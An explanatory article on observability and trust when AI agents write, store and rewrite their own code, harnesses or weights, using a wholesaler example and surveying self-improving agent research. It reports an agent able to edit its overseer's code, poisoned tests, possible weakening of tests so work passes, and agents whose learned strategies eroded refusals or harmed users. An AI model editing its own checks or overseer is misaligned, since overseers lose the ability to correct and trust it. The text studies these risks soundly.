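# Observability and trust in systems where AI agents write and run their own code

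## Agents that write and run programs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The simplest agents pick from a short list of actions that their developers prepared, such as searching the web or adding a calendar entry. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can do more because they can write and run programs. A program may be one line that lists the files in a folder, or several hundred lines that download data, clean it and send the results to a customer. Some agents save the programs that worked, and some also edit the instructions and code that control their next run.

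Operating a system in which AI agents write and run their own code raises two practical problems, observability and trust. Observability is the degree to which an observer can work out what happened inside the system from the signals it gives off. Trust here means relying on a part of the system without checking each thing it does. Engineers have long dealt with both problems in ordinary software, where only people write and change the code, but in these systems agents do so too.

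### One turn of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex works from the inside, and the outline fits most agents. An invented example makes it easier to follow. A wholesaler buys from three suppliers, each of which publishes its prices on a website, and the wholesaler wants an agent to write a price report every morning. A single pass round the loop goes like this:

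1. The software around the model assembles a prompt, which is the full text that the model will read. It holds standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may request, a description of the agent's folder and permissions, and the user's message: "Write today's price report."
2. The model reads the prompt and produces an output, which is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call.
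3. In this case the output requests an action. It names the shell, the program through which a computer accepts typed commands, and supplies a command that creates a file called fetch_prices.py and runs it.
4. The surrounding software executes the command, since a model can only produce text. The new program contacts the three websites, picks out the prices and prints them as a table.
5. The software appends the printed table to the prompt as the result, or the error message if the program failed. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses again.

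The passes continue until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool. Bolin counts everything from the user's request to that message as one turn, which could include hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the whole conversation to the model on each pass, so the model works only from that text. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and engineers call this limit the context window. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted.

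On this first run, the prompt contains the code of fetch_prices.py because the model has just written it. On a later run, the prompt may contain only the command that starts the program and whatever the program prints. In that case, if the program visited a fourth website without printing anything about it, the prompt would contain no record of the visit.

### The software and records around the model

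The harness is all the software around the model in those steps. It builds the prompts, runs the actions, stores the agent's memory and writes the logs. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) define it a little more narrowly in *VeRO*, as the prompts, tools and control flow that wrap a model, and they attribute an agent's performance to both the harness and the model. They also point out that harnesses are code. An agent that can edit code can therefore edit a harness, including its own, if it has write access to the files.

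The harness keeps a log of each run, called the trajectory. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sequence of triples, each containing a thought, an action and a result. In one run it reproduces, a Codex agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. In one triple, the agent thought that three generic titles looked suspicious, ran a command to display those entries, and saw that their publication identifiers had implausible prefixes. A reader can follow the agent's path quite well from this record, but it does not show what happens within a single action. When the action is to run a script, the trajectory holds the command and the printed output, but does not record which files the script opened or which hosts (other computers) it contacted.

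A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and hosts a program can reach. For the price report, a sensible sandbox would let the agent write to one folder and contact three websites. An agent said to run in a sandbox may have tools that the sandbox doesn't cover, so coverage should be checked for each tool. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools, have to enforce their own limits.

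Agents also load skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that someone has prepared in advance for particular tasks. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format for its model Claude. The Agent Skills standard requires only one file, SKILL.md, and allows further folders for scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup the agent loads only the name and a short description of each skill, and it reads the rest if the description seems to match the task. It can run a skill's scripts without loading them into the prompt. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents with a script that extracts a form's fields, which Claude can run without loading either the script or the document. This saves space in the prompt and makes the step repeatable, but it also means that the agent can run code it has not read.

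The last basic concept is the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's content. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Somebody who reviewed fetch_prices.py on Monday and wrote down its hash can check on Friday whether the same file is still in use. The hash doesn't show whether the program is safe or correct.

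### Three lifetimes of generated code

Agents put the programs they write to uses that differ mainly in how long the code lasts.

Agents run many of their scripts only once. For example, an agent that needs the average of a column writes four lines, runs them and reads the number. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned acting through code into a general method called CodeAct, in which every action is a piece of Python code whose output or error message goes back to the model. They measured success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than with actions in fixed text formats. A script that runs only once can still do lasting damage, for instance by deleting a folder.

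A stored tool is a program that the agent keeps so that later runs, or other agents, can call it. An early example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 wrote programs to carry out tasks in the game Minecraft. Another instance of GPT-4 judged whether each program had accomplished its task, and those that passed went into a library for later tasks. Commercial products now encourage this practice too. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to save approaches that worked as reusable code within a skill, and the company hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Storing tools saves the agent from solving the same problem twice, but a mistake in a stored tool recurs in every run that calls it and can spread to newer tools that depend on it.

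An agent's actions have the furthest-reaching effects when they change what governs its own behavior. Self-modification means an agent changing the instructions, tools, harness or model weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) that its later runs will use. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) describes self-improvement in similarly broad terms, in which a model can rewrite its own weights or improve the training pipeline and deployment system to make a better successor possible. Self-modification ranges from ambitious cases, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own source code, to modest ones, such as an agent adding one sentence to its own instruction file.

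An agent can improve its performance by modifying its own harness. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that searches its own trajectories for recurring failures, proposes small changes to its harness, and keeps a change only after regression tests check that it has not broken what worked before. On Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the share of held-out tasks completed rose for all three models tested: from 40.5% to 61.9% for MiniMax M2.5, from 23.8% to 38.1% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and from 42.9% to 57.1% for GLM-5. The starting harness was minimal, so a mature commercial harness might gain less.

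Without tests, rewriting can make an agent's skills worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote skills written by human experts, with no task, trial run or judgment to guide them. Every model performed worse with the rewritten skills on every benchmark, and after thirty rounds the average loss on SkillsBench, a benchmark for agents that use skills, was 15 points. Each skill became more like what the model would have written from the topic alone, and the expert's less familiar knowledge disappeared first. The two projects changed different things and used different benchmarks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of testing, but the results do show that an agent does not automatically improve its own guidance by editing it.

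Ursekar and colleagues asked coding agents to improve other agents in 105 runs across five benchmarks. The coding agents could change any part of the target program, but showed a strong bias toward changing its prompts rather than its architecture. If agents that edit themselves share this bias, many self-modifications will look like small changes of wording, which a code reviewer could easily miss.

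### How common the practice is

The clearest figures come from AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code became available as a research preview in February 2025. These figures are self-reported and describe a private codebase. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the count conservative because the attribution has gaps and because the remaining lines include automatically generated code as well as code typed by people. Its leaders have publicly estimated a share of 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

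These numbers call for caution because lines of code measure only quantity, as Anthropic concedes, and its engineers still direct and review the work. The company also has a commercial interest in how such numbers look, and Fortune reported that it was preparing to go public at the time (Nolan, 2026).

Other firms also report heavy use of coding agents. *The Emerging "Harness Engineering" Playbook*, a newsletter article, quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that some of the company's engineers had told him Codex now "writes essentially all the code" for them, though not everyone there works this way. The article also reports that coding agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than a thousand merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a week. These are second-hand reports of what companies say about their own operations, so they suggest a trend but don't establish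 a rate for the industry.

None of these figures measures how often agents keep their own tools or edit their own harness. Agents can write a large share of merged code while running on a harness that only people change, and this still seems to be the usual arrangement in commercial products. In *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, Wang and Akella (2026) report growing interest in agents that modify harness code, but they describe Claude Code and Codex as relying on fixed rules chosen by their developers, such as the length at which the harness shortens a conversation. Changes to skills are more established, and *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* describes models as increasingly maintaining skills by rewriting them.

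### The price report, continued

The invented example of the wholesaler's price report can be extended by a few days to include a stored tool and a self-modification. On Monday the agent, called the report agent from here on, writes fetch_prices.py, compares the table it produces with the three websites, and finds every price correct. The agent then saves the program in a shared folder as a stored tool, with the description "returns current supplier prices."

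On Wednesday a second agent, which drafts the wholesaler's purchase orders, finds fetch_prices.py. It reads the tool's description but never opens the code, and it begins to call the tool each morning.

The following Monday, one supplier's website is down and the report goes out late. The report agent adds a line to its own instruction file saying to use the last known price if a supplier's page does not load, so that the report is on time. The next day, the harness loads that line into the prompt with its other instructions, and the report agent revises fetch_prices.py to match. When the website fails again, the ordering agent issues the same command as before and receives a table in the same format. One price is several days old but is not marked as old, and the ordering agent uses it to draft an order.

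The ordering agent's orders are now less reliable, although nobody attacked the system or changed the agent, and each change elsewhere was reasonable on its own. Monday's comparison with the websites was accurate, but the program it checked no longer runs.

The system's components are all the models, harnesses, tools, memory stores and agents that can shape an action. The stale price raises three questions about them. What information does the ordering agent have about fetch_prices.py and the agent that maintains it, and how would it find out that either had changed? What justifies relying on the table, when the only test was run on an earlier version of the script and the agent that wrote the current version works under instructions it wrote for itself? How much of what happened could the wholesaler reconstruct afterwards, if the ordering agent's trajectory contains one familiar command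 and a plausible list of prices?

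## How a code-writing loop differs from a multi-agent system

In a multi-agent system, several agents, each with its own role and state, work together through messages or shared files. The wholesaler's two agents fit that description. The trouble with the stale price began when the report agent rewrote a program that both agents used. Although the result resembles an ordinary coordination failure, its cause cannot occur in a system where only people change the code.

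### What changes and what stays constant

Four parts determine how an agent acts at a given moment: the model M, the harness H (including the standing instructions it loads), the tools T, and the memory K (notes, messages and working files). If each part can change over time, the agent at time t is (M(t), H(t), T(t), K(t)).

In a multi-agent system with fixed code, each agent is (M, H, T, K(t)), where only the memory K(t) changes over time. Developers decide before the run which agents exist, which tools each can call and which channels connect them. Messages and notes accumulate during the run, but a list of components made at the start stays accurate throughout.

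A code-writing loop is an agent loop in which the agent writes programs, runs them and may keep them for later runs. Its set of tools changes during a run, because each program the agent writes is a new component. The harness can change too if the agent is able to edit it.

| System | Model | Harness | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents with fixed code | constant | constant | constant | changes |
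| Agent that writes scripts and discards them | constant | constant | change within a run | changes |
| Agent that keeps its programs as tools | constant | constant | change from run to run | changes |
| Agent that edits its own harness | constant | changes | change | changes |
| Model that edits its own weights | changes | constant | constant | changes |

"Constant" here allows for changes made by people outside the system, who can record when they made them. For example, a provider may update a model, or an engineer may correct a prompt. Starting more copies of an agent from a developer-written template also leaves the code unchanged. The distinction between harness and memory is partly a convention, since a file of notes becomes a set of instructions once the harness loads it into every prompt.

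The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) defines a narrower category, in which an agent must retain its updates, reuse them in later work, and perform better than it did before. The last condition suits research on improvement, but it would exclude the report agent, whose edit made its prices less reliable. An operator needs to notice harmful changes at least as much as helpful ones, so for observability it makes more sense to ask only whether the code changes.

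The number of agents is a separate matter, as the wholesaler's system shows at different stages:

| | Fixed code | Changing code |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | An assistant that adds calendar entries through actions its developers wrote | The report agent alone, once it saves fetch_prices.py |
| **Many agents** | A researcher, a writer and a checker that exchange drafts under prompts people wrote | The report and ordering agents, which share fetch_prices.py while one of them rewrites it |

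### What follows when the code can change

In a code-writing loop, a component's past behavior is weaker evidence of how it will behave now. If a fixed program has returned correct prices a hundred times, those results are direct evidence about the next call, because the same program will run, as long as the inputs are similar. If an agent has since edited the program, the results came from an earlier version, and they are evidence about the new one only if there is reason to think the edit preserved the tested behavior.

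One agent can also influence another without sending it a message. A fixed agent affects another through text or data that the second agent receives, so a log of messages and shared data could in principle capture all of that influence. The report agent affected the ordering agent by changing a program that the ordering agent already trusted, and the ordering agent's trajectory did not show the change.

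Finally, an event in the outside world can change only K, the memory, in a fixed system, but in a code-writing loop it can also change T and H. The supplier's website failure was only data on Monday, but by Tuesday it had led to a new rule in the report agent's instructions and a few new lines in fetch_prices.py. Text can also steer a language model in a system with fixed code, but only while it remains in the prompt or the memory. An edit to the code persists after that text is gone. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) shows how poisoned tests can exploit this persistence to make later versions of an agent write insecure code.

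### The failures researchers have catalogued

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) is the best-known catalogue of multi-agent failures. Cemri and colleagues read records of runs and classified the failures they found. Their taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The examples in the table come from two papers that apply it, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) and *LumiMAS* (2025).

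| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% | An agent disobeys its task or role, or repeats steps it has finished |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.94% | An agent withholds critical data, ignores another's input, or acts against its own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | 21.30% | An agent stops too early, or checks its output badly or not at all |

The shares are best read as rough proportions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* says they are based on more than 200 records from seven frameworks, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 1,600 records, also from seven frameworks. The collection presumably grew between editions.

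All of these failures can also occur in a code-writing loop, and the stale price resembles two of them. The report agent withheld the fact that a price was old, and the ordering agent did not verify the table. But both labels describe conduct within a run, and neither identifies the edit that made the tool unreliable. A researcher who had only the ordering agent's trajectory could apply the second label without learning that the tool had changed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy, also classifies failures in conversations, and draws on discussions over several rounds that ended in a wrong answer.

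Repairs also differ. *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes Cemri and colleagues as arguing that better models alone will not remove these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organization. In a fixed system, developers can redesign the organization once, for instance by adding a verification step, and the step will stay in place. If an agent can edit the harness, someone also has to check that the step is still there.

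### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Three self-modifying research systems keep the underlying model fixed and change the code around it. They differ in how much of the improvement process the agent can edit.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took their name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin version relies on tests. It begins with one simple coding agent, which has a shell and a tool that can only view or overwrite whole files, and builds up an archive of descendants. Each round has four steps:

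1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favor high scorers with few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed, together with the results of tests the parent never saw, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code. The result is the child.
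4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to 200 tasks.

A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The odds in the first step come from a weight

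w = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the share of tasks the agent solved, c is the number of its children that can edit code, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An agent's probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose that the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score s | Children c | σ(10(s − 0.5)) | Weight w | Probability |
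|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 24% |

C has the best score, but the system has already explored it four times, so B is the most likely parent. Even A could be chosen. This is meant to let the search build on mediocre versions that may lead to better ones.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first. On the full Polyglot benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts of the design removed. The SWE-bench score fell to 39.7% when the system always chose the best scorer as parent, 39.0% when the original agent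 made every edit, and 23.0% when the system always built on the latest agent. One full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. The models involved are now old, so the gains are more informative than the scores.

The diagnosis step's contribution is less clear. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reanalyzed the public logs and found 145 edits where one could check whether the child solved the task that had prompted the edit. Only 12 did, against 16.4 expected if the choice of task had made no difference. In a simulation where edits had no effect on average and the system kept and built on the variants that did well, the best SWE-bench score had a median of 51%, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues observed. These results don't prove that selection alone produced the gains, because an edit that helped with every failure equally would not show up as targeted,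 and the test could easily miss a small effect. But they do mean that a rising score is poor evidence that the agent understood its mistakes.

The same logs show how much an edit weakens earlier evidence. Out of 58 tasks in the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6, so the total hardly changed even though about 13 individual results did. Some of those changes are noise, because each agent took the tests only once. He also found that children inherited most of the measured difference in score between their parents, with a regression slope of 0.65. A parent's overall score is therefore a fair guide to its child's, but its success on a particular task is a weaker one. Many edits failed outright, and Zhang and colleagues report that only 51.3% of the agents generated on SWE-bench had basic code-editing ability.

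*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system with a simpler rule for choosing which agent writes the next version. SICA also keeps an archive, but the best performer so far always makes the next edit. Half of the performance measure is the benchmark score, a quarter rewards low cost (falling to zero at $10 per problem), and a quarter rewards speed (falling to zero at 300 seconds). A wrong answer that costs $1 and takes a minute earns 0 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.425, while a correct one that costs $8 and takes 270 seconds earns 0.575. Any run that times out loses half its value.

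SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a best of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Version 12 solved 44% of the tasks, version 13 only 27%, and version 14 reached 53%. Chance alone can move a score on 50 tasks by several points, but 17 points is a large drop, and version 12's score was a poor guide to version 13's. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the underlying models already did well, the agent found little to improve.

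SICA also has an overseer, a model that runs every 30 seconds by default, checks for loops or drift from the task, and can send the agent a warning or cancel its work. The agent is allowed to edit the overseer's code. Robeyns and colleagues describe the overseer as part of the starting point, so a later version of SICA might run under a different overseer or none.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out to remove an assumption behind both systems, that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code. This is probably true of programming, but may not be true of reviewing scientific papers. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a diagnosis step that people wrote for coding tasks and that the agent cannot change. A hyperagent is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the task agent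 and itself. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the program. If it writes a better way of tracking results, its descendants will use that method when they plan their own edits.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report medians over five runs on held-out tests:

| Task | First agent | Best hyperagent | Comparison |
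|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot coding (full benchmark) | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, from a start of 0.142 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630 for an existing reviewer agent |
| Writing reward functions for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 for the default reward function |

The zero in the second row exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format and part of the improvement came from fixing that. With the meta agent held fixed, the scores on paper review and robotics were 0.0 and 0.213, which suggests that modifying the meta agent did help. However, a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customized for the two tasks reached 0.590 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. In the main experiments, people still controlled how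 the system chose parents and scored results. The agent could also change the selection rule only in preliminary trials.

### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint posted on 16 November 2026, extends self-modification to the model itself. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session in which it could access and change its weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times to compare answers with and without an edit. The session blocked the usual training methods, so every change came from code that the model wrote.

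The model's main weakness was that it often repeated itself until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. In eight sessions, the surrounding software tested each proposed edit on reserved problems. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It increased one numerical setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers ran out of space afterward. The improvement seems to come more from reduced repetition than from better mathematical ability.

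Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, although Fan and colleagues describe the model in use as only getting better over the sessions. The model doing the editing also kept the same weights throughout a session. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had ruined its answers, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the outlet's automated newsroom, reported finding no independent replication as of 26 November.

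Models had already helped change their own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own training data and settings, and an ordinary training procedure then updated the weights. Fan and colleagues' method needs no training run, and each session that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor. If the result holds up, an operator who checks the hashes of an agent's harness and tools will also need to check the hash of its weights, because this kind of edit changes no other file.

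### Are successive versions a multi-agent system?

One can object that all this describes a multi-agent system spread over time. If each version counts as a separate agent with fixed code, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a group of agents that influence one another by editing files. Rong He describes such systems similarly, as a population in which some agents revise others and an evaluator selects among the results. The resemblance is stronger in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its system can show a failing agent the record of an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the archive, and ask the failing agent to adapt whatever worked to its own code. Although the two agents exchange no messages, one influences the other's code.

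Engineers can always relabel one agent with a changing harness H(t) as a series of agents 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a constant harness. This is useful because whatever they know about fixed agents then applies to each version for as long as it runs.

Counting each new version of an agent as another member of the group does not give developers the list of components they would have before running a fixed system. The versions are created during the run, and their code depends on which tasks failed and which edits worked, so nobody can test them all in advance. Editing is also a stronger influence than messaging. An agent can ignore a message, which Cemri and colleagues count as a failure, but edits determine how the new version will treat every message it receives.

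The ordering agent is harder to reconcile with the objection. Nobody edited its instructions or harness, and fetch_prices.py is a program rather than an agent. To describe the system as a series of fixed agents, one would have to say that a new ordering agent came into being the day the report agent rewrote the script. That is coherent, but only someone who knows that the script changed, and when, can count agents this way, and the ordering agent did not have that information.

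The difference shrinks when people control releases. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code writes much of the code for its own later versions, with human review. If reviewers approve each version and nothing can alter it until the next release, the system behaves like one with fixed code between releases. The report agent's edits, by contrast, took effect the next time the script ran, with no release for anyone to approve.

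## What components must know about one another

The ordering agent could have found out that fetch_prices.py had changed, because the file was in a shared folder it could read. But it never opened the file, so it did not know about the change. In the 1980s, computer scientists precisely defined this difference between having access to information and knowing it, for networks of separate computers. Their definitions also help show how much the components of a code-writing loop need to know about one another.

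### Available information, knowledge and common knowledge

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) define what a component knows in terms of its view, which is whatever part of its history it can draw on at a given moment. The component knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which its view would be the same. The actual situation is one of these, so a component can know only things that are true.

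An agent's view is roughly the text in its prompt. When the supplier's website failed for the second time, the ordering agent saw a familiar command and a table of prices. It could have seen the same text if the website had worked and every price had been current. So the agent did not know whether the prices were current, even on days when they were.

Halpern and Moses then distinguish several ways a group can know a fact φ. In the table, Kᵢφ means that component i knows φ, and in the examples, φ is "fetch_prices.py can return old prices."

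| State of the group | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge, Dφ | Anyone who knew everything the members know would know φ | One agent knows that the program falls back on a saved file, and another knows that the file can be days old |
| Someone knows, Sφ | Kᵢφ for at least one member | The report agent, which made the edit, knows φ |
| Everyone knows, Eφ (also called mutual knowledge) | Kᵢφ for every member | The ordering agent has read the new code too |
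| Higher levels, Eᵏφ | E¹φ = Eφ, and Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ) | At level 2, each agent also knows that both of them know φ |
| Common knowledge, Cφ | Eᵏφ for every k | The levels continue without end |

All these levels coincide if the components' knowledge depends only on the contents of a shared memory. A shared folder does not meet this condition, because what an agent knows depends on its prompt, and a file is not in the prompt until the agent reads it.

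The definitions also make the difference between fixed and changing code more exact. A fact that holds at every moment of every possible run is common knowledge without anyone sending a message. If only developers can change a program, and they do so only between runs, "this program never returns an old price" can be such a fact. Once an agent can edit the program, the statement is false in some possible runs. The other agents then no longer know it, even if nobody ever makes the edit, unless their views would reveal the change.

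The definition counts a component as knowing everything that follows from its view, even what it fails to work out. This is a limitation for language models, because an agent can have the full code of fetch_prices.py in its prompt and still overlook the line that reuses old prices. The definitions therefore set an upper limit on what an agent can know from its view. If the view leaves a question open, even a better model can only guess at the answer.

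### Why common knowledge is out of reach

Common knowledge matters when components must act together. In the standard example, two generals will win only if they attack at the same time, but their messengers may be captured. The wholesaler would face the same problem if its price table were changing from prices per item to prices per case of twelve and both agents had to switch on the same morning. If only one switched, every order would be wrong by a factor of twelve, so neither agent would switch unless it was certain that the other would.

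The report agent sends a message proposing that both agents switch on Friday. It can't tell whether the message arrived, so the ordering agent sends a confirmation. Now the ordering agent can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and it knows that the report agent will not switch without it. If the report agent confirms in turn, it can't tell whether that message arrived either. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge about what the other agent knows, but a guaranteed joint switch requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of messages is enough.

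A more elaborate exchange does not help, as an argument by induction shows:

1. Suppose that some procedure guarantees a joint switch once k + 1 messages have arrived.
2. The sender of the last message switches without knowing whether that message arrived.
3. The procedure never lets one agent switch alone, so the other agent must switch even if the last message is lost.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and k messages are enough.
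5. Repeating the argument removes every message. The agents would then switch without any communication, which is impossible because the ordering agent would never have heard of the plan.

Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if messages can be lost, communication cannot make any fact common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without it. Facts can still become common knowledge in other ways. For instance, if all components can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

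Reliable delivery does not give two components common knowledge of a message if its timing is uncertain. Suppose that every message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds. The sender must wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has the message, and 2ε seconds to be sure that the receiver knows this. Each further level of knowledge about the other's knowledge takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it. A shared clock solves the problem if the message includes the time when it was sent, because both sides can then count on its arrival by a known moment. Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems always have some imprecision in timing, and that strictly speaking they cannot attain new common knowledge.

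Halpern and Moses explain that real systems can coordinate because most tasks need less than common knowledge. It may be enough for everyone to learn a fact within a few seconds of one another, or eventually, or by a set time on each component's own clock. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) takes up the same paradox and proposes a notion of common knowledge that works in changing settings where the traditional kind does not arise. If messages can be lost, it is impossible to guarantee that the other agent will even eventually switch, but sending several copies can make it very likely. If each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three of three copies is one in a thousand.

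The wholesaler can avoid the need for both agents to switch together by having the report agent publish the new table under a new name and keep producing the old one until the ordering agent has switched. The ordering agent then needs to know only which table it is reading. Reliance on stored tools is usually one-sided like this, so ordinary knowledge about the tool is enough.

Halpern and Moses also say that components may safely act as if they had common knowledge when none of them will ever receive information that contradicts that assumption. They call this condition internal knowledge consistency. It works well for computers that pass through the phases of a calculation at slightly different moments. It is a poor standard for the price report, because the ordering agent could go for weeks without seeing anything that contradicted its belief while the wholesaler placed orders at the wrong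 prices.

### Repairing the price report

To give the ordering agent the knowledge it lacks, engineers commonly name versions by hash, state the program's interface and run shared tests.

**Naming versions by hash.** Suppose the shared folder stores every version of fetch_prices.py under its own hash. The hash of the version the report agent checked on the first Monday begins with 7c1e, and the hash of the edited version begins with b940. The ordering agent calls the 7c1e version by its hash, so it still gets that version after the edit. It can now tell which code is running, and the comparison with the three websites applies to that code.

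The hash doesn't tell the agent what b940 does differently, and it covers only the file itself. If the program reads the rule about last known prices from a separate settings file, its behavior can change while its hash stays the same, so the version's name should cover the settings too. No hash covers the suppliers' websites, and a redesigned page could make the old version pick out the wrong number. (Engineers can also link hashes in a chain to protect logs, which a later section explains.)

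**Stating the interface.** An interface is a statement of what a program accepts and what it returns. The description "returns current supplier prices" was a vague interface, since it left open what would happen if a page did not load, and the report agent did not update it after the edit. A better one would require the program to return the age and status of each price:

| Product | Price | Fetched | Status |
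|---|---|---|---|
| Olive oil, 1 liter | €6.40 | Today, 06:00 | Current |
| Rice, 5 kg | €8.10 | Friday, 06:00 | Last known |

The ordering agent can now refuse any price that is more than a day old. The harness can check that the columns are present and the dates are in the right format, but it can't verify from the table alone that a date is correct. A faulty version could put today's date on Friday's price.

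A shared test can catch a program that returns old prices without marking them, as version b940 does. The test simulates a supplier's page that does not load, gives the program a price saved on Friday, and passes only if the table shows Friday's date and the status "last known." The folder keeps each result with the hash of the version tested.

If the report agent reads the test before editing the program, it also learns that some other component depends on the age of the prices. However, tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. An agent that can edit both the program and the test could also weaken the test, perhaps because its failures kept delaying the report.

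With all three repairs in place, the ordering agent knows that the code it calls passed a particular test and that each price has a date. The report agent does not have to know that the ordering agent knows this, so the system can work without the higher levels of knowledge.

### Lessons and tools in a common store

The repairs are manageable for one program and two agents. A larger system may store thousands of tools and notes from past work, and its agents retrieve whatever resembles the current task. An agent that retrieves an entry knows that the method worked before, but it may not know why.

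Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied what happens when agents learn from such entries. They use "misevolution" to mean changes an agent makes to itself during ordinary work that lead to harmful results without any attacker. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving programming problems and writing down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without the strategies in the prompt. Adding the strategies lowered the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the only comparison was with a prompt that lacked the strategies, the experiment doesn't show whether the strategies themselves or simply the added programming text weakened the refusals.

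In an experiment closer to everyday office work, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. They tested seven models, and both a model and a person judged the answers. With the records in the prompt, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of the cases. In one medical case, an agent that had earned good feedback for reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the records, no model chose such an action in any case.

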